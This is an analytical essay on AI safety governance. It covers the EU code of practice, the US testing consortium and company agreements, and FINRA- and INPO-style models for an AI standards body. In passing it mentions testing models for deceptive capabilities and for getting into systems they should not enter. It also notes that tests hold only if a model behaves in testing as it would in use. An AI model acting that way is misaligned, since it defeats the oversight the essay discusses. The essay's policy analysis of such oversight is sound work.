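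Publishing a framework proved easier than agreeing on whether a company had followed it. xAI replaced its draft framework several months after its own deadline. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full safety information. Google insisted that it was honouring the commitments, and no one was responsible for settling the dispute.

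Since then, California and the EU have made much of what companies promised in Seoul compulsory for the largest developers. The commitments now matter mainly for companies and countries that those laws don't cover.

### A European code with a law behind it

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm from threats such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The act is fairly general about how to comply, and a code of practice supplies the detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

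Independent experts, rather than companies or officials, wrote the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission appointed 13 of them as chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups, and they took comments from about 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, campaigners and copyright holders. The experts began in September 2024, published three drafts and finished on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Nine months was still quick for a detailed text with so many contributors, given that the Global Network Initiative's founders needed eighteen months to draft their principles.

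The independent chairs gave the code a better claim to fairness than if its signatories had drafted it, but some groups still objected. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained that developers got separate meetings with the chairs while other participants had much less access. A coalition of copyright holders rejected the final copyright chapter. Developers have a reasonable claim to extra time with the chairs when the subject is how they test their own models, but a weaker one when it is copyright.

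Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that the first signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral. Many of the 26 were small firms far from the frontier, so the total is not very informative. No Chinese developer was on the first list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign because it believed the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. By February 2026 there were 29 signatories, including Anthropic, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

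Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the act either way. The European Commission has confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. For signatories, it concentrates on checking whether they follow the code. A developer that refuses to sign must demonstrate compliance another way and persuade the Commission that its method is adequate. Signing therefore reduces a company's work and uncertainty but doesn't protect it from punishment. The Commission can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

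That power took effect only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did, so Meta's refusal had few consequences at first. On 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, security and outside evaluation, and that some of those requests went to developers of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies had signed the code, so signing does not prevent questioning by the regulator.

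A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, has been deciding what the code means in practice since February 2026. At its fourth meeting, in July, the AI Office explained that developers' risk assessments should account for how people use a model after its release. Developers may make "marginal risk" arguments, which claim that a model adds little to existing dangers, only in exceptional circumstances and with strong evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

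This lets the AI Office clarify the code in weeks instead of reopening the text. The drawback is that the discussion is between companies and their regulator. The campaigners who commented on the drafts are not on the taskforce, although the AI Office publishes reports of its meetings. They can join a separate advisory forum on the AI Act, which in November elected one co-chair from a campaigning organisation and one from business.

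The code has firmer support than the White House commitments had, because it rests on a statute rather than a presidential invitation, but the EU can weaken its own law too. It has already postponed the act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, though not the duties on developers of general-purpose models.

### The American consortium

In February 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), opened a consortium with about 200 members. NIST's (2024) member list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Bank of America, universities, independent testing groups such as Apollo Research, and the AFL-CIO union federation's technology institute. Few bodies created by AI companies have had such broad membership. But members joined by signing research agreements with NIST, which set the agenda.

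In March 2025, after the change of administration, NIST sent members a new agreement that dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. The previous version had encouraged work on finding and correcting discrimination by AI models. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI's new tasks included testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

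The consortium became the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026, by which time it had grown to about 280 members. NIST put more emphasis on innovation and the adoption of American AI, and gave the consortium six task groups, which deal with matters such as evaluation methods, documentation and draft standards. Some safety work remains, as one of the groups is a revived one on chemical and biological security and another looks at bias and other limitations of language models.

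Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST admits new members with relevant technical skills on a first-come, first-served basis, so nothing guarantees a balance between companies and the people their products affect. Members who disliked the new purpose could only accept it or leave. The campaigners in the Fair Labor Association had far more power, because three of them could block any change to its code.

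It is hard to judge how much harm the redirection did, because the consortium had little to show beforehand. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had never shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments, a practice that began under the administration that founded the consortium. In the White House study, every company earned a point just for belonging to the consortium, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used it to give the government confidential information.

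The institute's direct agreements with developers did better. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. The government renegotiated these agreements after the change of administration, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own in May 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none.

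The testing probably lasted because both administrations wanted to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid or make a nerve agent, but work on discrimination lost its support when the presidency changed hands. Companies also had reason to continue, since CAISI can test models in classified settings and draw on experts from several agencies. The arrangement needs little agreement, because a developer and an agency can settle the terms of a test without finding objectives that 280 organisations will accept.

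### A partnership of governments

Canada and France wanted an international panel on AI like the UN's climate panel. The United States at first stayed out, then joined in 2020, partly to influence the project and to build a group without China. Fifteen founding members launched the project that year as the Global Partnership on AI. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) describes three problems that followed.

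One problem was that centres in Montreal and Paris ran the expert groups that did the work, so the other member countries felt that the body belonged to Canada and France. It was also short of money, because the founders had kept expected contributions small or voluntary to attract members, and governments find it very difficult to pay for a centre run by another government. Staff changed often. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs $5 million to $7 million a year, less than some AI companies spend in a day, guaranteed for five years.

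The third problem was the most serious. Experts joined because they expected to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted from the beginning that policy was for governments and wanted the experts to produce practical tools. The experts grew frustrated and produced little of use. Meanwhile the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that hosted the Partnership's secretariat, was producing a definition of AI, a way of classifying AI systems and a project to track AI incidents.

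In July 2024 the OECD's head announced that the Partnership would merge into the OECD's AI work. The Partnership's membership had nearly doubled to 29 by then, and the merger brought the total to 44 countries. The Partnership kept its name and gained a steadier budget, but it lost the independence its founders had wanted. Brookings expected the combination to be much stronger, though its account is favourable to the OECD throughout. In 2025 the OECD began publishing companies' own reports on how they apply the G7's voluntary code. These reports partly provide the public disclosure that the White House commitments lacked, but nobody independently verifies them.

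The Partnership never wrote rules for companies, so its failure doesn't show that governments make safety codes weaker. Its founders, like those of the German textile partnership, did not settle early on who would pay. The experts' frustration could easily recur in an AI safety body that invited both researchers and officials without deciding whether the researchers' conclusions would bind anyone.

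### The same companies on different terms

AI safety bodies differ in too many ways for a simple comparison between those that involve governments and those that don't. Following the same few companies from one code to the next removes some of those differences.

| Company | White House commitments | Seoul framework by March 2025 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed in July 2023, scored 67% to 83% | Published | Signed |
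| Meta | Signed in July 2023, scored 67% | Published | Refused |
| Cohere | Signed in September 2023, scored 43% | Published | Signed |
| IBM | Signed in September 2023, scored 53% | Not published | Signed |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not published | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Draft | Signed the safety chapter |

The five companies in the first row joined everything, so we can't tell from their behaviour which form of government involvement mattered. They also produced most of the good results, so high compliance in a future body that includes them will mainly reflect their membership.

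IBM and Mistral both failed to keep the Seoul promise on time, when the only penalty was some bad publicity, but both signed the European code, which is backed by a regulator. Segerson and Miceli's model of the regulatory threat would predict this. However, IBM may have given up little by signing, because the code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and Mistral, as a French company, would have found it awkward to refuse. Signing is also only a promise to follow the code. The AI Office sent out its first formal questions in August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the code has changed how either company tests its models.

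Meta accepted promises that nobody could enforce but refused to sign the EU's code, which came with a regulator. Meta may have wanted to avoid being held to safety rules, or it may have objected to other parts of the code, as xAI did. xAI accepted the safety chapter but objected to the rest, especially the copyright rules. Because the code covered three subjects, a developer that mainly wanted to protect its access to training data had a reason to refuse all of it. A government that wants every frontier developer to sign a safety code could remove that reason by dealing with copyright separately.

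## Should an AI standards body answer to a public supervisor?

A developer that sells AI models in Europe answers to a regulator that can fine it. In the United States, developers and officials spent the second half of 2026 arguing over whether a private standards body should answer to a public regulator too. Most proposals borrow from FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokers, whose rules need a federal agency's approval. Another precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operators (INPO), which American power companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident. No agency approves INPO's standards, but a regulator can shut down its members' plants.

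### How the SEC supervises FINRA

In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations that would police their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The largest association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to become FINRA. A firm that sells securities to the American public generally has to join, and about 3,300 firms belonged in 2023. Their fees pay for FINRA, which gets nothing from Congress. FINRA kept working during the federal shutdown in autumn 2025, when the SEC sent most of its staff home.

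To change a rule, FINRA files the proposed text with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide but can extend this to 240. FINRA usually consults its members before filing, so an important change can easily take more than a year. The SEC can also rewrite or delete a FINRA rule on its own initiative.

Discipline follows a similar path. If FINRA accuses a broker of overcharging customers, a hearing officer and two people from the industry decide the case. The broker can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

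This supervision did not prevent a serious failure in the 1990s. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that Nasdaq dealers rarely quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at or above a quarter of a dollar, which raised dealers' profits at investors' expense. The SEC investigated, and in 1996 it censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police its members and made it commit $100 million to better enforcement.

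Two academics spotted the problem before the SEC did, even though the SEC had by then supervised the association for more than fifty years. They could do so because share prices were public, whereas nobody outside an AI company has comparable data on how its unreleased models behave. But once the problem was known, the SEC could force the association to change, a power nobody had over Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code.

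### The Alpine case

Because FINRA can put a firm out of business, it faces constitutional limits that a private club does not. Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, tested those limits. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion over the fees it charged customers, and told the firm to stop the conduct in the meantime. FINRA later accused Alpine of breaking that order thousands of times and began a faster proceeding, in which expulsion could take effect before the SEC reviewed the case.

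Alpine argued that FINRA, a private company, was exercising government power without government control. In November 2024 a divided federal appeals court agreed in part. It held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision, but it let the rest of the proceeding continue. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. The appeals court's ruling was preliminary and dealt only with expulsion, so FINRA's ordinary work went on.

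In 2020 Congress set up a private authority to write national safety rules for horse racing, under the Federal Trade Commission. An appeals court struck the arrangement down in November 2022 because the commission could not change the authority's rules on policy grounds. Congress gave the commission that power about six weeks later. Courts have since disagreed about other parts of the racing law, but the 2022 ruling is further evidence that a private body that makes binding rules needs a public agency with real control over it.

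Suppose Congress created an AI body like FINRA, and its testers found a few days before a model's release that the model could break into hospital networks. After *Alpine*, the body might not be able to ban the release on its own. Congress could require developers to wait for an agency's decision, or let the agency issue an emergency order on the testers' advice. Either way, the agency would have to be ready to decide within days.

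A purely voluntary body avoids this problem because a company it expels can still sell its products. This makes it legally simple for the body to expel a member whenever its own rules allow, but it also gives members much less reason to fear expulsion.

### Nuclear operators and their regulator

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A valve had stuck open similarly at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier, but no one had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set its own standards of excellence and check that companies met them. The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December.

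Roughly every two years, an INPO team that includes engineers and operators on loan from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant. They watch people at work, compare what they see with INPO's standards and grade the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The grades are not public, but the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* described annual meetings where the industry's chief executives learned how one another's plants had done, so an executive with a poor grade had to face his peers.

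Insurance adds to the pressure. Federal rules require a plant's owner to carry about $1 billion of insurance to stabilise and clean up the reactor after an accident. The main supplier, a mutual insurer owned by the power companies, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, so a company would find it very hard to leave INPO even though it is legally free to.

Nuclear companies also share the cost of one another's accidents. If claims from the public exceed a plant's liability insurance, every other operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. A badly run plant is therefore a financial risk even to companies in other states.

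None of this was enough at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, and the company did little. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's first recovery plan focused on the control room staff. INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company's directors that the real problem was at a higher level of the company. The company's president and chairman left in 1988, and the plant restarted the next year.

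INPO had made much the same criticism before the shutdown, when the company could still ignore it. Once the plant was closed, the directors needed the regulator's permission to restart it and earn money again, and they were unlikely to get it while the industry's own experts were calling the company's leadership unfit. INPO knew what was wrong before the NRC acted but lacked the NRC's power. Both bodies were necessary, though the case also shows that a company can ignore its peers for a long time if it doesn't fear the regulator.

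INPO's frankness depends on secrecy. A public interest group asked the NRC for some of INPO's reports in 1984, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them confidential, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. The NRC tried to leave training largely to INPO's accreditation programme, but a court ruled in 1990 that this was not enough, because Congress had told the NRC to issue binding requirements.

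The safety record improved greatly. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO was not solely responsible, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and an idle plant loses money. INPO and the NRC also both missed serious damage at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the earlier valve had stuck. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor.

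An attempt to copy INPO in offshore drilling went less well. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar institute and warned against putting it under the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group. In 2011, the industry founded its Center for Offshore Safety within that lobby group. The commission had also seen that INPO would be hard to copy, because most nuclear operators in the 1980s were local monopolies with little to lose by showing visitors their methods, while drilling companies compete and guard their technology.

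### From a supervised body to a voluntary accord

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American AI standards body modelled on FINRA, with a supervisor from the start. Developers would submit their best models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need top researchers and a lot of computing power, The Straits Times reported.

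Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan along FINRA's lines, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The Council on Foreign Relations article of that month called the form reasonable but said most of the difficult decisions were still open. CAISI, which tests models for the government, was the obvious federal agency to do the technical work. But it had no permanent director, because its head had just resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

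After the draft order stalled, The Information reported on 24 September that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would have no supervisor. According to Stan, later reports said the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

Five days later the White House produced an agreement of its own, though with no supervisor in it. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", generally known as the White House Accord. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers:

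1. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous capabilities, and for signs that they are getting into computer systems they should not enter.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

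The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The text calls these steps critical whether or not the law requires them, and adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in time. This leaves room for a future law but commits nobody to supporting one. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* interprets the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

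The accord is sensible as internal control. Banks use a similar arrangement of operating staff, internal checkers, auditors and board committees, but bank supervisors can read the auditors' reports and act on them. Under the accord, every report goes to the company's own directors, and the company chooses its auditor. The Global Network Initiative, which checks how internet companies handle government demands, at least requires its members to pick assessors from an accredited list and gives campaigners a say in the result.

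Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono called the accord "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for tighter rules and pointed to models that their companies had voluntarily held back (Grande, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, 2026). They evidently did not think the accord they had signed was enough.

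The task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| By | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they will introduce the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
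| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check. Several companies published safety frameworks only because the Seoul commitments of 2024 set a deadline. The order is odd, though, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably audit against. The companies stressed that standards for auditing still needed work, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. An auditor hired in December might spend the first weeks helping to decide what to measure, which is useful but a poor start for someone meant to be independent.

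### Has the Standards Authority started work?

In September, the three companies hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of the year or early in 2027. The name was tentative, and the working group was still considering candidates for chief executive. OpenAI had confirmed only that work on such a body was under way. Some websites have described the authority as a working organisation, but better sources do not support this.

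The December meeting is further evidence that the Standards Authority was not yet running. According to TNOnline, the signatories chose the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing consortium, to coordinate their work on the accord. The authority would have been the natural choice if it had been open, since its planned duties included certifying auditors. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December 2026. The authority might still open on schedule, but its rules, budget and powers are still only planned.

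| | FINRA | INPO | Standards Authority, as planned | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | Firms that sell securities to the public | Nobody by law, but the main insurer requires it | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who can reject its standards | The SEC | No agency | No agency | No agency |
| What can happen to a company that fails | Fines, or expulsion from the business | A poor grade, higher premiums and, if the regulator agrees, a shutdown | Not settled | Nothing stated |

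### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, and wrote on 13 September that the dispute is over who writes them and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Consistent with this position, Cohere signed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November, whose signatories promised to allow some independent testing and give early warnings, according to BetaKit.

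A rule can favour large companies without anyone intending it. Suppose testing and audits cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with $200 million in revenue would spend 10 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $40 billion would spend 0.05 per cent. Charging fees according to revenue helps only a little, because most of the expense is in doing the tests. The laboratories can reply that a dangerous model is just as dangerous if a small company releases it. That justifies applying the rules to any developer whose model reaches a certain capability, but not letting three companies set the threshold.

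A public supervisor is one of the better answers to Gomez's objection. The law forbids FINRA's rules from burdening competition more than the law's purposes require, and the SEC has to check this before it approves a rule. Small brokerages also elect their own representatives to FINRA's board. A company harmed by the rules can therefore object to someone other than its competitors. Outside the Standards Authority, Cohere could object only by bringing an antitrust claim in court.

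### Who pays, and who appoints

Finance has tried self-regulation for longer than almost any other industry, and the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, has drawn lessons for AI from its mixed record. The Nasdaq dealers' own association let much of their misconduct go unpunished. American accountants reviewed one another's auditing until Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then gave the job to a new board under the SEC. Credit rating agencies, paid by the bonds' issuers, gave high grades to mortgage securities that failed in 2008.

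In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy worry about the credit rating case in particular. They note that FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry ones, but that even public governors can acquire conflicts of interest over time. They would separate three jobs from the start: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, building the testing equipment, and carrying out the evaluations. AI companies would not fund the definitions but would pay for shared equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that already runs AI benchmarks.

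This would stop a developer from threatening to withdraw its funding when it dislikes a standard. But the definitions would then depend on funding from foundations or the government, and governments cut budgets too, as the German textile partnership found. The three jobs also affect one another. A company that pays for the testing equipment can influence which dangers the equipment can detect, and testers will struggle to apply a definition that relies on something the equipment can't measure.

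A compulsory levy might work better than either. The accounting board set up after Enron charges listed companies a fee they can't refuse, so no single company can buy influence by paying or punish the board by stopping. Hassabis is right that frontier testing costs too much for most charities, but taking industry's money is much less of a problem when the law sets the amount and requires payment.

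Stavros Gadinis, a law professor who has written about political control of financial regulators, argues for keeping an AI body independent of the White House. The accounting board and FINRA both answer to the SEC, but the accounting board is more exposed to elections because the SEC appoints its members. The SEC pushed out the board's chair within months of each change of administration in 2021 and 2025. FINRA's board chooses its own chief executive, and Robert Cook, who took the job in 2016, kept it through three changes of president.

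The usual reply is that elected officials should control decisions this important, because a model that can attack power stations is a matter of national security and a private board has no mandate to accept that risk for the country. This is a good argument for giving an elected government the final decision on a particular release. It is a weaker one for letting the White House choose who measures what the model can do, because officials most need an honest measurement when they would prefer a different answer. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI risk as "hoaxes" two weeks before he signed the accord.

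### Competing private regulators in California

California lawmakers have considered a third design. Under SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the state attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary. In the bill's early form, a developer with a certified model would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not become law that year.

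It draws on an older proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the required outcome and private regulators compete to achieve it. Competition could suit AI safety because nobody knows the best way to test a model. One certifier might rely on automated attacks and another on watching how people use the product, and the state could learn from comparing them.

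Developers choose their own certifier, and would naturally prefer one that is quick, cheap and unlikely to fail them. Credit rating agencies had the same reason to please their customers. The attorney general could revoke a lenient certifier's licence, but probably only after something had gone wrong, and would need technical staff to notice the leniency sooner. Legal protection also makes a certifier's mistakes more serious, because someone injured by a certified model may lose part of a claim on the judgement of a company that the developer paid.

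SB 813 at least rewards companies with legal protection for submitting to outside checks, while the White House Accord offers them no reward. A narrower version of the bill could protect only developers whose certifier the state assigns. This would reduce competition among certifiers somewhat, but it would also remove most of their incentive to be lenient.

### Few firms and no agreed test

FINRA has thousands of members, so it can expel one without much effect on its budget or on the market. If six AI companies funded a standards body equally, losing one would cost it a sixth of its income. The other five would also be judging a rival whose products and staff they know well. They might be too harsh, or too lenient because they expect to be judged themselves. INPO is the better guide because pressure among chief executives works when there are few enough of them to meet in one room, and AI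 has even fewer than nuclear power did.

But AI companies compete far more directly than nuclear operators. A power company in Ohio lost nothing if an engineer from Georgia saw its control room, while an OpenAI researcher who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn about training methods worth billions. Inspectors would therefore have to be public employees or permanent staff, rather than staff on loan from competitors. AI companies also do not have to pay for one another's accidents. A shared insurance pool like the nuclear industry's could change that, and it would give each company a financial reason to care about the others' safety.

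Measurement is a bigger problem for both models. A FINRA examiner can calculate whether a broker holds enough capital, and INPO can count unplanned shutdowns. By contrast, the Council on Foreign Relations article points out that AI benchmarks quickly become too easy, that many results have unreported uncertainty, and that a certificate can be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model.

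Rare failures are especially hard to rule out by testing. If testers run a model 300 times and see no dangerous behaviour, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 runs without a failure, or 10,000 a day throughout Hassabis's thirty-day review. That is feasible for short tasks but difficult for ones that take an AI agent several hours. The result also holds only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use.

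Frequent model releases favour standards that are easy to revise. If an AI standard needed approval like a FINRA rule, which can take up to 240 days at the SEC, it could be obsolete before it applied. INPO can change what its inspectors look for without outside approval. A law could combine the two approaches by having an agency approve broad requirements, such as independent testing for cyber capabilities before release, and letting the standards body choose the tests.

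### Foreign developers

An American licence condition would apply to foreign companies that sell in the United States, as securities law does to many foreign brokers. It would have little effect on a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, because that developer would have no American licence to lose. INPO did not face this problem because reactors cannot be distributed over the internet.

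Other governments are also unlikely to accept the verdict of an American industry body. Australia's plan, as summarized by Piper Alderman, would require every frontier AI company operating there to allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. The National reports that Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of countries willing to regulate. A developer could end up sending much the same test results to an American standards body, the European Commission and an Australian regulator.

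That duplication is expensive, but it weakens the case for avoiding public supervision altogether, because the large developers will answer to some public authority anyway. If the American body's tests were good enough for foreign regulators to rely on, its members could test once and give the same results to several regulators. Regulators would be more willing to rely on the tests if the body had independent governors and let officials see its methods, neither of which requires giving the White House control.

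### A supervisor that may change its mind

The SEC was designed to withstand elections, with five commissioners who serve staggered five-year terms and no more than three from one party. That protection has weakened. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies, including the SEC, to send their significant regulations to the White House for review, and in June he dismissed a member of the NRC. An AI body under either kind of agency would have to expect pressure from whoever is president.

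A hostile supervisor could do great harm to a body like FINRA by refusing to approve stricter rules and deleting existing ones. A body like INPO could keep its standards and continue inspecting, but companies might ignore the results, as the Philadelphia Electric Company did before 1987. The second kind of harm is easier to repair because the inspectors would still have their skills and records, which a later government could use immediately.

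On this evidence, an AI standards body needs a public authority that can stop a dangerous release more than it needs one that approves all its rules. The authority would need a legal right to see the body's findings so that it could act on warnings. Companies would probably share less with the body as a result. The nuclear industry faces a similar problem, because NRC inspectors work at every plant and INPO's visitors know that the inspectors will learn of serious problems.

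Neither Congress nor the White House Accord has created such an authority for AI. If a company's auditor reports in 2027 that its controls are failing, the accord makes a committee of the company's own board responsible for ensuring they are fixed. The European Commission or California might ask for the report, but the accord gives the president who signed it no power to act.
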